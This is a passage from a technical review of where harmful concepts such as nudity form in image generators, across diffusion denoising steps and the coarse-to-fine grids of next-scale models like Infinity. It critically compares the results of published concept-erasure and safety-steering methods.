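Repeating the fixed-prompt test at every step would show when a detector starts to detect harm in the image itself. An AUROC near 0.5 in the early steps could mean that the outcome is still undecided or, with a deterministic sampler, that it is fixed but too hard for the detector to read. "A crowd, a man and a rope" would be a good first prompt.

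## Changing image diffusion at chosen denoising steps

A probe that detects nudity at step 5 may only be detecting the word "naked" in the prompt. An intervention gives stronger evidence. The researcher changes something at step 5 and lets the run finish. If the nudity is gone from the finished picture, whatever they changed helped to cause it. The picture also shows what else the change affected, which a probe can't reveal and which matters most for selective editing.

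Failed interventions are harder to interpret. The edit may have been too weak, or the concept may have entered the image another way, since the model receives the prompt again at every step. A success can also mislead if the edit removes benign content, as when replacing the whole sample with fresh noise, which might well remove the nudity but would also remove the beach.

### Moving objects and changing styles

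The most systematic comparison of stages comes from Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025), in *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*. They worked with Stable Diffusion 1.4 and a tool called a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. For an activation vector $x$, it computes

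$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}(x-b))\big), \qquad \hat x = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b$$

Here $x$ has 1,280 numbers and describes what one block of the network adds at one location in the picture. The encoder scores 5,120 features and keeps the 10 or 20 highest. Each kept feature contributes its column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, called its *concept vector*, to the reconstruction $\hat x$. The researchers trained separate autoencoders for the first, middle and last of 50 denoising steps. To name the features, they used image-recognition models to outline the objects in finished pictures, then matched each feature to the objects whose outlines it overlapped.

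With these names, they could predict where each object in a prompt would end up. They scored each prediction by dividing the area where the predicted and actual outlines overlap by the total area the two outlines cover. At the first step the score was about 0.26, although the model's estimate of the finished picture still showed nothing recognisable. For two outlines of equal size, that score means that about 41% of each lies inside the other. By the middle step, the predictions were close to their best.

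The early score would be easier to judge alongside a score for guessing the layout from the prompt alone. One of the paper's prompts asks for men walking on dirt with palm trees in the background, and most people could sketch that layout without seeing any activations. Some layout information should be present early anyway, because the starting noise and the prompt determine the whole image when the sampler is deterministic, as it is in this paper.

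The interventions show what can still be changed in the image. In the layout test, the researchers tried to confine an object, such as a dog, to one quarter of the picture by adding its concept vectors in that quarter and subtracting them elsewhere. They repeated this for ten objects and all four quarters. In the style test, they added a vector for cartoons, beach scenes or paintings at every location, using 1,000 prompts.

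| Stage of the edit | Object in the chosen quarter | Picture closer to the target style | Visual change from the style edit (LPIPS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 80% | 69% | 0.65 |
| Middle | 35% | 93% | 0.39 |
| Final | 23% | 78% | 0.11 |

(The paper's prose swaps the early and final success rates for style, but its individual results average to the figures here.)

The chance level in the layout test is 25%, so only the early edits clearly worked. In one middle-stage run, a teacup turned into a book, while the large book that should have moved stayed in place. Early style edits rearranged the picture without applying the style. Middle-stage edits changed the style and left the objects in place, and final-stage edits changed little besides texture.

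However, the layout edits used a strength setting of 4,000 in the early stage, 400 in the middle stage and 1,000 in the final stage. Tinaz and colleagues needed the high early setting, and they suspect this is because other paths through the network carry the original information around the edit. The difference in strength could therefore explain some of the gap between 80% and 35%. I doubt it explains the whole gap, since the middle-stage edits already distorted the picture at their lower setting. The final stage was also only half as long as each of the others.

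The style test counts any increase in CLIP similarity as a success. A random change would presumably raise the similarity about half the time, so a success rate of 69% is unimpressive. Turning a photograph into a cartoon has to change how it looks, and LPIPS can't distinguish that change from damage to the rest of the image. For the layout edits, the evidence of preservation consists of example pictures, such as one in which the edit moves a bee and the flower remains.

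The average similarity between different features fell from 0.43 at the first step to 0.34 at the last, so early features overlap more in meaning. Editing one feature early is therefore more likely to affect something else.

Tinaz and colleagues did not test any harmful concepts. If editing harmful scenes works like editing dogs and books, separating the man from the rope would have to happen early in denoising, while giving a gun an orange tip might work much later.

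### Safety steering in diffusion transformers

Stable Diffusion 1.4 uses an older type of network called a U-Net. Newer generators such as FLUX.1 and Stable Diffusion 3.5 use transformers instead, and Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers*, built a safety method for them called SafeDIG. They paired each harmful prompt with a minimally rewritten safe one, recorded the difference between the two sets of activations, and trained sparse autoencoders on these differences. During generation, SafeDIG either pulls an activation $a$ toward the autoencoder's output $\hat a$,

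$$a' = (1-\beta)\,a + \beta\,\hat a,$$

or pushes it away from features associated with harm. They call the two operations Blend and Repel. On the I2P prompts, with ten images each, SafeDIG lowered the share of images that Q16 or NudeNet flagged from 24.7% to 11.5% on FLUX.1, and from 45.7% to 25.7% on Stable Diffusion 3.5.

Most of the study's comparisons are between blocks at different depths in the network. On FLUX.1, steering in the blocks that process text and image as separate streams left 18.9% of images flagged. Steering in the later blocks, which merge the two streams, left 24.4%, almost the same as no steering. Every block runs at every denoising step, so this comparison doesn't show how the choice of step affects the result.

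The evidence about steps is a case study in the appendix, which reports that steering at later timesteps gave stronger safety effects but also larger visible changes. With the example prompt "zombie apocalypse, 1900's photo", the strongest setting (Repel at a strength of 0.6 with "50 steps") replaced the zombies with ordinary people in suits. The case study includes no success rates or measurements of the change.

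It isn't clear that the study varied *when* the steering happened. The paper reports that pictures often became safer at later timesteps even without steering, when there was no intervention to time. "50 steps" may therefore refer to a longer run, especially as the paper's stated settings for its case studies are 20 to 30 steps. A longer run would also give the steering more opportunities to act. According to the paper's limitations section, the study did not trace its effects to particular timesteps.

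Even with a clear set-up, a single prompt would be weak evidence. A setting that works on only one prompt in five has a 20% chance of succeeding on a single test prompt, and the chance of a success is higher if someone tries several settings and picks the best. The claim that later edits change the picture more also conflicts with the style edits of Tinaz and colleagues, where LPIPS fell from 0.65 to 0.11 as the edits moved later. The case study justifies running the experiment properly, but I would not use it to choose a stage.

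### Erasure methods that choose a stage

Erasure methods for older versions of Stable Diffusion have been more deliberate about timing. Three of them work by altering *classifier-free guidance*, the usual way of making a picture follow its prompt. At each step, the model predicts the noise once with the prompt ($\hat\eta_c$) and once with an empty prompt ($\hat\eta_\varnothing$), then exaggerates the difference:

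$$\hat\eta = \hat\eta_\varnothing + s\,(\hat\eta_c - \hat\eta_\varnothing)$$

The bracket is the push that the prompt gives the sample, and $s$ is its strength.

Safe Latent Diffusion, which Schramowski and colleagues introduced together with I2P, adds a prediction for a text that lists unwanted content, from "hate" to "cruelty". It subtracts the push of this text wherever the user's prompt leads in the same direction. The subtraction begins only after a *warm-up* of several steps, so that the composition can form first. The researchers recommended a warm-up of 5 to 20 steps and advised against exceeding half the run. They offered four settings:

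| Setting | Warm-up steps | Safety strength | I2P images flagged | FID on ordinary captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | – | – | 39% | 14.43 |
| Weak | 15 | 200 | 29% | 15.81 |
| Medium | 10 | 1,000 | 19% | 16.90 |
| Strong | 7 | 2,000 | 13% | 18.28 |
| Maximum | 0 | 5,000 | 9% | 18.76 |

The table can't show how much starting earlier contributes to greater removal and damage, because the safety strength also rises 25-fold as the warm-up shrinks, and three other parameters change as well. The weak setting usually removed superficial blood splatters but not severe injuries, which would be expected from either a late edit or a weak one.

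TRCE concentrates on the beginning of the run. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *TRCE*, first edit the layers that read the prompt, so that a sexual prompt acts like a similar prompt about clothed people. They then train the model on the first 25 of 50 steps with the loss

$$\max\big(\|\hat\eta - f_{\text{safe}}\|^2 - \|\hat\eta - f_{\text{unsafe}}\|^2 + m,\; 0\big)$$

where $f_{\text{safe}}$ and $f_{\text{unsafe}}$ are the original model's guided predictions for a safe and an unsafe prompt. The loss reaches zero once the new prediction is closer to the safe one by a margin $m$. They tested each part alone, on sexual prompts from I2P and on prompts from an attack called MMA-Diffusion:

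| Version | Unsafe images, I2P | Unsafe images, attack | FID against the original model's images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 34.7% | 79.0% | – |
| Early steering only | 13.9% | 35.0% | 11.03 |
| Prompt edit only | 5.1% | 7.8% | 11.94 |
| Both | 1.3% | 1.4% | 12.08 |

Early steering alone removes more than half of the unsafe images and worsens FID the least. Chen and colleagues attribute the remaining unsafe images to the prompt, which keeps guiding the later steps toward sexual content. The methods ranked in the same order when they erased all seven I2P categories at once. The share of flagged images fell from 35.6% to 12.0% with early steering, 3.6% with the prompt edit and 2.0% with the combination.

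This ablation compares the parts of the method but keeps the training window fixed, so it doesn't show whether the early half is the better place to steer. Training a version on steps 26 to 50 would have tested that. With the same window, dropping a term that holds the model's unprompted predictions in place cut unsafe images from 1.3% to 0.2% but worsened FID from 12.08 to 14.64.

*Set You Straight* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025; not the group behind the critical-window theorem) takes the opposite approach and protects the early steps. It builds on an experiment in which guidance follows the prompt at first and then reverses, pushing the sample away from the prompt. Steps count down from 50 to 1. Reversing at step 45 destroyed the structure of the picture, and reversing at step 25 affected only fine details. Reversing at step 35, after 15 steps of normal guidance, turned a doctor into a model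 and a man into a woman, and both still looked natural. These results are example pictures without scores.

Their method, ANT, trains this reversal into the model. For nudity, the switch comes at 43 on the same countdown, so only the first seven steps are protected and the erasure covers the other 86% of the run, although the paper describes ANT as acting in the "mid-to-late" stages. The first ten steps are protected for celebrities and the first three for art styles.

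On the full I2P set, ANT reduced the number of exposed body parts that NudeNet detected from 743 to 23, while FID rose only from 14.04 to 14.44. The timing can't explain much of this reduction, because versions of ANT that trained different weights in the model left 295 and 323 exposed body parts.

In the clearest test of timing, Li and colleagues erased 100 celebrities from a model and checked how well a face-recognition system could still identify them and 100 others. With the erasure loss applied at all steps, the system recognised 1.9% of the erased celebrities and 77.9% of the others. Applying the loss only at the later steps erased slightly less and preserved slightly more, with 3.1% and 80.9% recognised. Adding terms that explicitly preserve the early and unprompted predictions made a larger difference, giving 4.3% and 88.1%.

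The researchers suspect that timing alone had so little effect because the model uses the same weights at every step, so training on late steps also changes the early ones. TRCE's training on early steps presumably affects later steps in the same way. Methods that alter the denoising run rather than the weights, such as Safe Latent Diffusion, can confine an edit to chosen steps much more strictly.

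### Powerful early edits, late edits that spare the scene

An early edit can still change what the picture shows and where, so it often changes the whole scene. A late edit keeps the scene but may come too late to remove unwanted content, and the cutoff can fall early in denoising. *Uni-AdaVD* (2026) removes a concept from what the prompt contributes to the picture. Doing this only in the first 6 of 30 steps was enough to remove the cartoon dog Snoopy, but starting after step 6 did not reliably remove him. In *SPARE* (2026), changing the prompt from "green apple" to "red apple" after the first few steps no longer changed the apple's colour. An apple's colour is a coarse feature because it covers a large area.

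ANT seems to contradict this, since it doesn't edit the first 14% of the run and still removes most nudity. The kind of edit may explain the difference. Uni-AdaVD withholds the concept, which doesn't remove a Snoopy already in the sample. ANT pushes against the concept, so it can also undo some of what is already there. How late an edit can start therefore depends on the kind of edit as well as the content.

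TRCE and Uni-AdaVD also differ on whether an early edit is enough. Sexual content came back later in the run in TRCE, but Snoopy didn't in Uni-AdaVD. One possible reason is that Snoopy needs a particular outline, which forms early, while a model can undress a figure late without moving it. TRCE's early steering may also have been too weak. Neither study tested the other's concept, so both explanations are guesses.

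*Not All Steps Matter* (Bandara, Kumari and Cheung, 2026) provides the best measurements of timing for harmful concepts. It compared prompts such as "A photo of a woman" and "A photo of a nude woman" and measured how much the extra word changed the prompt's contribution at each of 30 steps. The effect faded fastest for 12 mostly harmful concepts, including nudity, gore, weapons and hate symbols, more slowly for 12 objects, and slowest for 12 art styles. These measurements track the prompt's influence, and the picture itself may become harmful at a different time.

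From these profiles they derived a schedule. Let $c_t$ be the strength of the concept at step $t$, $g_t$ the strength of the unrelated content that shares its directions, and $r_t$ the fraction of both that the edit suppresses. The schedule minimises the damage $\sum_t r_t^2 g_t^2$ while removing at least $R$ of the concept in total, so $\sum_t r_t c_t \ge R$. If $g_t$ is about the same at every step, as they found, the best $r_t$ is proportional to $c_t$. Suppose the concept has strength 3 at one step and 1 at another, $g_t$ is 1 at both, and $R = 2$. Suppressing half at both steps does 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50 damage. Suppressing 0.6 at the first and 0.2 at the second removes just as much of the concept but does 0.36 + 0.04 = 0.40 damage.

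In their tests, a method based on this schedule let through fewer attacks than uniform suppression and recovered most of the quality that uniform suppression had lost. The derivation assumes that removing a unit of the concept late is as effective as removing it early, but the Snoopy result suggests that late removal can be much less effective.

Other methods adapt their timing during generation. *GRACE* (2026) varies the strength of its edit from step to step. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* starts its guidance when the prompt steers the image in nearly the same direction as a harmful concept would, then keeps it on for the rest of the run. TIDIER avoids choosing between early and late steps by detecting harm late and rewinding to edit from an earlier step, but it must then generate much of the picture again.

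Safe Latent Diffusion, TRCE and ANT all measure suppression on unsafe prompts and FID on ordinary captions. Neither score measures how well the innocent parts of a harmful scene are preserved, although keeping them is the main reason to start an edit at a later denoising step. A direct test of both suppression and preservation on the same harmful prompts is still missing. It would apply one edit at a fixed strength, vary only its starting step, and record for each prompt whether the harm disappeared and how much of the innocent part of the scene remained.

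## Probing and erasing concepts in models that generate coarse images first

In a next-scale model, a researcher can edit the coarse picture directly by changing the single token in the first grid, the four tokens in the next, or the tokens in any finer grid.

Three studies from 2026 try to erase concepts from the same next-scale model, Infinity, but in different places. *SACE* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) trains its edit on the first grid alone. ScaleErasure (Wang and colleagues, 2026) leaves the first two grids untouched. LoCo, the method in *Localizing Concepts in Visual Autoregressive Models* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), picks individual sites across all the grids.

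### How Infinity builds a picture

*Infinity* (2024), by researchers at ByteDance, describes a text-to-image model with two parts. A tokenizer converts images into grids of tokens and back, and a transformer predicts the grids from a prompt, from smallest to largest.

The tokenizer starts from a feature map $F$, which has one vector for each small patch of the picture. It shrinks the map to 1×1 and rounds the result, which gives the first grid, $R_1$. It then enlarges $R_1$ to full size, subtracts it from $F$, shrinks the remainder to 2×2 and rounds again to get $R_2$, and so on. Each grid therefore stores a *residual*, meaning whatever the coarser grids have left out. Adding up the enlarged grids gives the picture so far:

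$$F_k = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathrm{up}(R_i)$$

With only two patches and no rounding, this is the Haar split again, with the average in the first grid and the differences from it in the second. A 1×1 residual adds the same vector everywhere, so on its own it can't put anything on the left or the right. (A patch's vector can also describe its surroundings, so the average may still contain hints about the arrangement.)

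Rounding keeps only the sign of each number in a vector, so a token is a string of bits. A 32-bit token has about 4.3 billion possible values, so Infinity predicts each bit separately instead of scoring every value. ScaleErasure reads and edits Infinity's raw scores for the bits, called *logits*.

The prompt influences the image in two ways. First, the model condenses the prompt's word vectors into a single start token, from which it predicts the first grid. Second, every transformer block has a cross-attention step, in which each position of the current grid takes in information from the individual words. Cross-attention operates at every scale, and the finer grids can also attend to the start token.

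Infinity is also trained to correct mistakes, because errors in coarse grids otherwise spread and ruin the image. During training, the researchers flip random bits in a grid and recompute the targets for the finer grids to compensate. An edit that removes nudity from a coarse grid may resemble such a mistake. If the prompt still describes nudity, the model might partly restore it in the finer grids, though none of the three erasure studies tested this.

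### What the measurements pick up

All three studies place most of the concept in the coarse grids, but each measures something different.

Wang and colleagues trained linear probes on Infinity's logits to tell safe from unsafe content. The AUROC was high at the early scales and fell gradually as the grids became finer. They conclude that an edit has to start early because the later logits contain little information about safety.

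The first point on that curve shows nothing about the picture, because Infinity computes the logits for the 1×1 grid before it has sampled any bits. Those logits depend only on the prompt, so a probe at this scale is classifying the prompt's text, as processed by the image model. Prompt leakage follows from the architecture here, whereas in the diffusion detectors it was a suspicion that needed a control experiment.

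The curve can fall even while a concept becomes easier to see in the picture, because the logits at a fine scale describe only that scale's residual, while the picture is the sum of all the grids so far. Each scale adds a grid and keeps the earlier ones, so by the data-processing inequality the best detector with access to all of them never gets worse. For example, a nude figure can become clearer from grid to grid while each new residual, which may contain only hair and skin texture, becomes less distinctive.

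Part of the fall could arise because the naked body covers a smaller share of the tokens in finer grids. Suppose a probe classifies each token separately, and every token carries the label of its image. In the 1×1 grid, the only token covers the body. In a fine grid, perhaps 5% of the tokens do, and the rest show sky or furniture. A probe that identified every body token but performed at chance on the rest would have an AUROC of 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.5, or about 0.53. Pooling the tokens of each grid before probing would avoid this.

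Yang and colleagues rely on attention from image positions to the word "nude", averaged over all 40 layers and the 28 attention heads in each. They subtracted the previous grid's enlarged map from each grid's average map, keeping only increases. The first, 1×1 grid scored 0.045, the next three about zero, and the later ones around a ten-thousandth of the first. They conclude that the first grid fixes the concept irrevocably, and call this the "Semantic Singularity Axiom".

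Much of this result follows from the subtraction itself. If every grid gave "nude" the same attention, 0.045, the measure would be 0.045 for the first grid, where there is nothing to subtract, and zero for all the others, even though the model attended to the word at every scale. The paper justifies the subtraction by arguing that each grid inherits repeated attention because it starts from an enlarged copy of the previous ones. But the model computes attention afresh for each grid, and attending to the word again can add something new.

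Attention is also a poor measure of information. An attention weight gives a word's share of what a position takes in, but the word's effect depends on the vector it supplies and on what later layers do with that vector. The paper explains that a few specialised heads may give "nude" a weight as high as 0.8, but averaging over 1,120 heads dilutes it. Averaging could also hide a few important heads at a fine scale. The curve comes from one prompt and one random seed.

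LoCo's measure is better. For each site, meaning one position in one grid at one layer, Jiang and colleagues multiply the attention $a_j$ to each word of the concept by the vector $v_j$ that the word supplies. In simplified form, with one attention head, the score is

$$\Big\lVert \sum_{j \in \text{concept}} a_j\, v_j \Big\rVert$$

The score is averaged over many prompts that mention the concept. A word now counts only if it also contributes a large vector. The score still doesn't show whether the rest of the network uses that vector.

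By this measure, the paper reports, the first two of the ten grids hold 94.7% of the concept signal. It doesn't define the percentage exactly. The figure may come from averaging within each grid first, as LoCo's heatmaps do, which would give the single position in the first grid as much weight as the hundreds in a later one. It cannot be a share of the sites that LoCo edits, which are the top 5% of all sites. The first two grids have only five positions between them, whereas the fourth alone has 36 and each later one has more. The first two therefore contain under 1% of the positions, so more than four fifths of the edited sites must lie in finer grids.

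SACE and LoCo also list an author in common, Nanxiang Jiang, so their agreement about the coarse grids is not fully independent.

### Editing at the first grid

For a prompt with the word "nude", the first term in SACE's training loss pushes the logits of the 1×1 grid toward those for a neutral version of the prompt. This tends to flatten the logits, which makes the model pick bits almost at random, so a second term penalises flat distributions. A third term keeps the next three grids close to the original model's when the prompt is neutral.

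To test nudity, the researchers generated 100 images from ten explicit prompts and had 200 people judge them. They also adapted older diffusion methods by training them on the first grid only. ESD, from *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, is the most informative comparison:

| Measure | Unmodified Infinity-8B | SACE | Adapted ESD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images that people judged nude | 97.7% | 17.5% | 7.2% |
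| FID after nudity erasure | 25.3 | 23.5 | 52.2 |
| Success of Ring-A-Bell attack prompts | 67.4% | 44.6% | 45.3% |
| "Van Gogh" images with the style still detected | 64% | 8% | 48% |
| "Church" images with a church still recognised | 97% | 65% | 93% |
| Other objects recognised after church erasure | 73.2% | 67.7% | 72.1% |

Training on the first grid has a large effect on nudity, and SACE avoids the damage ESD does to ordinary images, at least as measured by FID. The other rows fit less well with the idea that the 1×1 grid fixes the concept. Ring-A-Bell, a set of prompts designed to get nudity out of protected models, still succeeds two thirds as often as it did before the edit. Two thirds of the churches also remain, even though SACE lowers the recognition of other objects more than any other method in the comparison. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that erasing objects remains an open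 problem. The edit may have been too weak, or the finer grids may generate the church from the prompt on their own.

The experiment doesn't confine the edit to the first grid either. SACE computes its erasure loss on that grid, but it changes weights in the cross-attention layers, which every grid passes through. Because the grids share these weights, there is no mathematical guarantee that detail at the finer scales stays untouched, although the paper claims one. Such a guarantee would also make the preservation term for the next three grids unnecessary. ANT found the same problem in diffusion, where training on late steps also changed the early ones.

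A theoretical argument in the paper starts from the area each token affects. On a 64×64 map, the single token of the first grid affects all 4,096 positions, while a token in the 6×6 grid affects about 114 (the paper prints 11). Area is a weak guide to meaning, though, because a uniform tint also affects every position.

The ablation that should settle the matter compares different sets of grids for the erasure loss:

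| Grids in the erasure loss | Attack success | FID |
|---|---|---|
| First only | 44.6% | 23.5 |
| First two | 55.8% | 22.6 |
| First four | 55.8% | 22.6 |
| All ten | 51.6% | 22.0 |

Adding grids seems to make erasure worse, but this comparison can't prove that the finer grids lack the concept. The preservation term stays on for the second, third and fourth grids, so the variants with more grids train the same layers toward conflicting goals, and the paper explains the weaker erasure by this conflict. The erasure loss is also an average over the chosen grids, so the first grid's share of the weight drops from all of it to a tenth in the last row. Even so, training on all ten grids erased more than training on four, which would make sense if the six finest grids, which have no preservation term, contribute something to the nudity.

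Attack success also varied with the preservation weight, from 51.9% at a weight of 0 to 61.8% at 1 and 44.6% at 2. These swings of 10 to 17 points, in no consistent direction, make the difference of 7 to 11 points between sets of grids weak evidence about scale. The study also has no variant trained on the finer grids without the first one.

### Leaving the first two grids alone

ScaleErasure starts editing where SACE stops. The model generates the 1×1 and 2×2 grids from the unsafe prompt as usual, and ScaleErasure then edits the logits from the third grid to the eighth. Wang and colleagues leave the first two grids unedited because changing them tends to shift the entire composition, and because they are too coarse to show where the unsafe content is. They also stop before the finest grids, where further guidance adds computation but removes little more unsafe content.

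At each edited scale, the method runs the model two extra times, once with an unsafe text such as "nudity" and once with "a person wearing clothes". For the bits it selects, it replaces the usual logits with

$$\ell = \ell_\varnothing + \beta\,(\ell_{\text{safe}} - \ell_{\text{unsafe}})$$

where $\ell_\varnothing$ are the logits without any text and $\beta$ is 3. The user's prompt doesn't appear in this formula at all, so the selection has to be good.

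Two masks select the bits in turn. A spatial mask picks the positions that match the unsafe text better than a list of unrelated words ("tree", "sky", "architecture" and so on). Within those positions, a bit mask picks the bits whose logits under the user's prompt almost equal those under the unsafe text, on the theory that the unsafe content already determines them. The spatial mask is fairly rough. On four test images, the area it shared with a hand-drawn outline was around half the total area the two covered.

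The ablation removes one part at a time. The failure rate is the share of images in which the detector still finds nudity:

| Version | Failure rate | FID on ordinary captions |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 9.99% | 2.91 |
| Without the spatial mask | 3.65% | 73.11 |
| Without the bit mask | 8.49% | 3.08 |
| Without the push away from the unsafe text | 22.56% | 2.94 |
| Without the pull toward the safe text | 20.52% | 2.34 |

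Dropping the spatial mask gives the most thorough erasure but ruins the model for everything else. This shows that an edit can remove a concept thoroughly without being selective, but it is less clear that it shows entanglement. Without the mask, the edited logits no longer depend on the prompt, so a caption about a bicycle also gets pushed toward a person wearing clothes. That would worsen the output for ordinary captions even if the concepts within each token were stored separately.

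Removing the bit mask, a more direct test of entanglement, barely changed either score. If a token mixes a naked breast with the beach behind it, choosing the right bits within the token should matter a great deal. From the third grid onward, choosing where to edit apparently accounts for most of the effect, and separating meanings within a token adds little.

None of the variants starts at the first or second grid, so the claim that these two are too entangled to edit rests on decoded pictures of each scale and on the failure of the spatial mask there. No experiment measured what editing them does to the output. The mask was almost certain to fail, since a 1×1 grid has one position and a mask can select only everything or nothing. The claim is still plausible, because a residual that adds the same vector everywhere can't be edited to change the man without also changing the rope. An edit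 to it could at most make such a scene less likely overall.

FID scores within this study need to be compared with care because small samples inflate them. The same version of the method scores 2.94 on 10,000 images and 52.92 on 500. According to the paper, the ablation used 10,000 images throughout, so its rows should be comparable.

Two further tests come closer to measuring selective editability. In the first, ten people rated how well each method preserved the unrelated parts of an image, across 20 groups of pictures. ScaleErasure scored 849 out of 1,000, and the best alternative, a version of Safe Latent Diffusion adapted to Infinity, scored 751. In the second, a pixel-level comparison of the backgrounds, that alternative did slightly better, scoring 18.2 decibels to ScaleErasure's 17.3. But it left 744 of the original 1,042 detections of exposed body parts, while ScaleErasure left 182.

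ScaleErasure is also the best evidence against SACE's axiom. If the 1×1 grid fixed nudity irrevocably, an edit that starts at the third grid should hardly work. But on the larger Infinity-8B, ScaleErasure reduced NudeNet's detections in the female category by 85%, from 317 to 49, without changing the first two grids. SACE reduced female breast detections on the same model by 73%, from 259 to 69. The two studies used different prompts and possibly different detector settings, so these figures don't reliably show which method works better.

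A cleaner experiment would switch prompts partway through. For every $k$, the model would generate the first $k$ grids from "a nude woman on a beach" and the rest from "a clothed woman on a beach", then do the reverse. The share of nude pictures at each switch point would show which grids determine whether the woman is nude, and the background would show what else the switch changed. The experimenter would also have to replace the start token at the switch, since the finer grids can still attend to it.

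Most of ScaleErasure's tests concern nudity and cartoon characters. For six other kinds of harm, including violence and hate, the paper reports how likely a classifier was to label an image unsafe. ScaleErasure averaged 15.6%, and the next best method averaged 19.2%. The table has no row for the unmodified model, so it doesn't show how much harm each method removed. It also doesn't separate harm that comes from an object from harm that comes from how things are arranged.

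### Choosing by layer, scale and position

LoCo treats scale as one of three coordinates. It ranks all sites by score, takes the top 5%, and either swaps in a neutral prompt at those sites or limits fine-tuning to them. LoCo uses a single map for each concept, averaged over many prompts, while ScaleErasure makes a new mask for each image. A fixed map suits a concept that usually appears in the middle of the picture, but it might miss one that doesn't.

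On Infinity-8B, the unmodified model produced 211 detections of exposed body parts and had an FID of 29.32. Jiang and colleagues then fine-tuned it with different kinds of selection:

| Selection | Detections | FID | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (whole model) | 82 | 30.14 | 35 min |
| Scale only | 159 | 48.24 | 12 min |
| Layer only | 96 | 33.21 | 10 min |
| Layer and scale | 87 | 31.87 | 8 min |
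| Layer, scale and position | 75 | 29.90 | 6 min |

Selecting by scale alone removed the fewest detections and did the most damage. The paper doesn't list the selected scales, but presumably they were the highest-scoring and therefore the coarsest. If so, editing the grids that hold 94.7% of the signal removed only a quarter of the detections, which is hard to explain if the signal marks where the concept can be removed. The result fits the idea that the concept can be read from the coarse grids but is entangled with other content there, so an edit affects everything, while the finer grids can still take the concept from the prompt.

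The full selection is only slightly better than no selection. Fine-tuning the whole model left 82 detections at an FID of 30.14, so the main benefit of choosing sites is that training is faster and uses less memory. The version without training changes the model's behaviour only at the selected sites, so it is the stricter test of whether those sites are selective. It left fewer detections (55) but raised FID to 52.42.

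A control experiment gives better support for the scores. On 500 prompts from their own benchmark, the researchers compared editing the top 5% of sites by score with editing the bottom 5% and a random 5%. CLIP similarity to the erased concept fell from 0.284 to 0.282 with the bottom sites, 0.252 with the random sites, and 0.185 with the top sites. Similarity to the background fell from 0.312 to 0.264 with the random sites, but only to 0.311 with the top sites. So the scores identify sites where an edit is fairly selective. They don't single out a scale, because the top 5% spans many scales.

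The team also tried every combination of layer and scale. The best region lowered similarity to the concept to 0.182, about the same as LoCo. This search could have identified the best scale directly, but the paper doesn't report which scales the region covered.

A more basic problem is that Jiang and colleagues call LoCo's second image model, HunyuanImage-3.0, a next-scale model, which conflicts with Tencent's own *HunyuanImage 3.0 Technical Report* (2025). They report that LoCo cut the model's detections from 652 to 112. According to Tencent's report, the model generates text one token at a time but produces images by diffusion, inside the same network. It denoises a full-size map of continuous values and has no sequence of grids. It also lacks the separate cross-attention layers that LoCo's formula assumes, because text and image tokens share one sequence and one attention step.

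It is therefore unclear what "scale" means in those results, or how a training loss for discrete grids applied to this model. The results can't count as a second confirmation that next-scale models place concepts in their coarse grids. Such a basic mistake about one of the main models tested is also a reason to want independent replication of the Infinity results.

### Training on every grid

Whether choosing a scale is worthwhile depends on how well a method works without choosing one. In *Closing the Safety Gap*, Zhong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) introduced S-VARE, which trains on all the grids. They first tried directly adapting an approach from diffusion models, training the model to make the same predictions at each scale for a "naked" prompt as for a neutral one. The pictures collapsed because each grid depends on the coarser ones, so small changes added up from scale to scale.

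S-VARE addresses this by training the model to predict each grid from the coarser grids that the original model generated from the neutral prompt. The model then only has to cancel what the word "naked" would still add at that scale. This closely resembles half of the prompt-switching experiment, and the size of the loss at each grid would be worth publishing. S-VARE also skips any token with fewer than a quarter of its bits wrong, because Infinity can repair errors of that size, and it adds a term that preserves the model's behaviour on neutral prompts.

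In the reported results on Infinity-2B, detections of sensitive body parts on ordinary test prompts fell from 158 to 5. Recognition of churches fell from 94.2% to 4.4%, while recognition of other objects barely changed, from 76.0% to 75.7%. The method also removed about half of the harmless exposed body parts, such as feet, which fell from 112 to 57.

SACE's reproduction on Infinity-8B looks like a different method. People judged 80.9% of its images nude, and 88% of the churches remained. LoCo's run on the same model falls in between:

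| Who ran S-VARE | Model | Detections on I2P | Reduction | Ring-A-Bell success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues | Infinity-2B | 362 → 97 | 73% | 75.9% → 7.4% |
| Yang and colleagues | Infinity-8B | 282 → 152 | 46% | 67.4% → 69.1% |
| Jiang and colleagues | Infinity-8B | 211 → 82 | 61% | – |

On I2P, the three runs differ in degree. On Ring-A-Bell, one run found a nearly complete defence and another found none.

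Several things could explain the gap. The models differ in size, and settings for one may not suit the other. Zhong and colleagues trained with the word "naked" and deliberately left out synonyms, while all ten of SACE's human-judged prompts use "nude". Zhong and colleagues show images in which synonyms fail to bring the nudity back, but they give no success rates. Wording can't easily explain the gap for churches, though. Yang and colleagues wrote their own implementation because, they say, the original was not open source, although the S-VARE paper links to its code. Their version also reverses a result on nudity. In the original study, the filter and the preservation term together made erasure much more thorough, but in the reproduction, the simpler method without them did better, leaving 71% of images nude compared with 80.9%. The obvious next step would be to run the original code on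 both models.

With the same NudeNet threshold, LoCo counted 211 exposed body parts in images from the unmodified Infinity-8B on all 4,703 I2P prompts, while ScaleErasure counted 1,067 on the 931 sexual prompts alone. Image size or detector version may explain the difference. Because the baselines differ, only changes within one study are worth comparing.

If the original S-VARE figures are correct, training on every grid erases churches far more completely than SACE does and affects other objects less, so there would be little reason to single out the 1×1 grid. But if the reproduction is correct, training on every grid barely works, and the main problem becomes deciding where to edit.

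## Harmful and benign prompts across the layers of language models

A language model writes one token after another and doesn't revise earlier ones, so it has no coarse version of its output that researchers could inspect before the details are filled in. Those who want to know where harmful text separates from benign text have therefore mostly compared layers. They train a probe on each layer's activations and look for the layer where the probe works best.

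### Depth as a stand-in for abstraction

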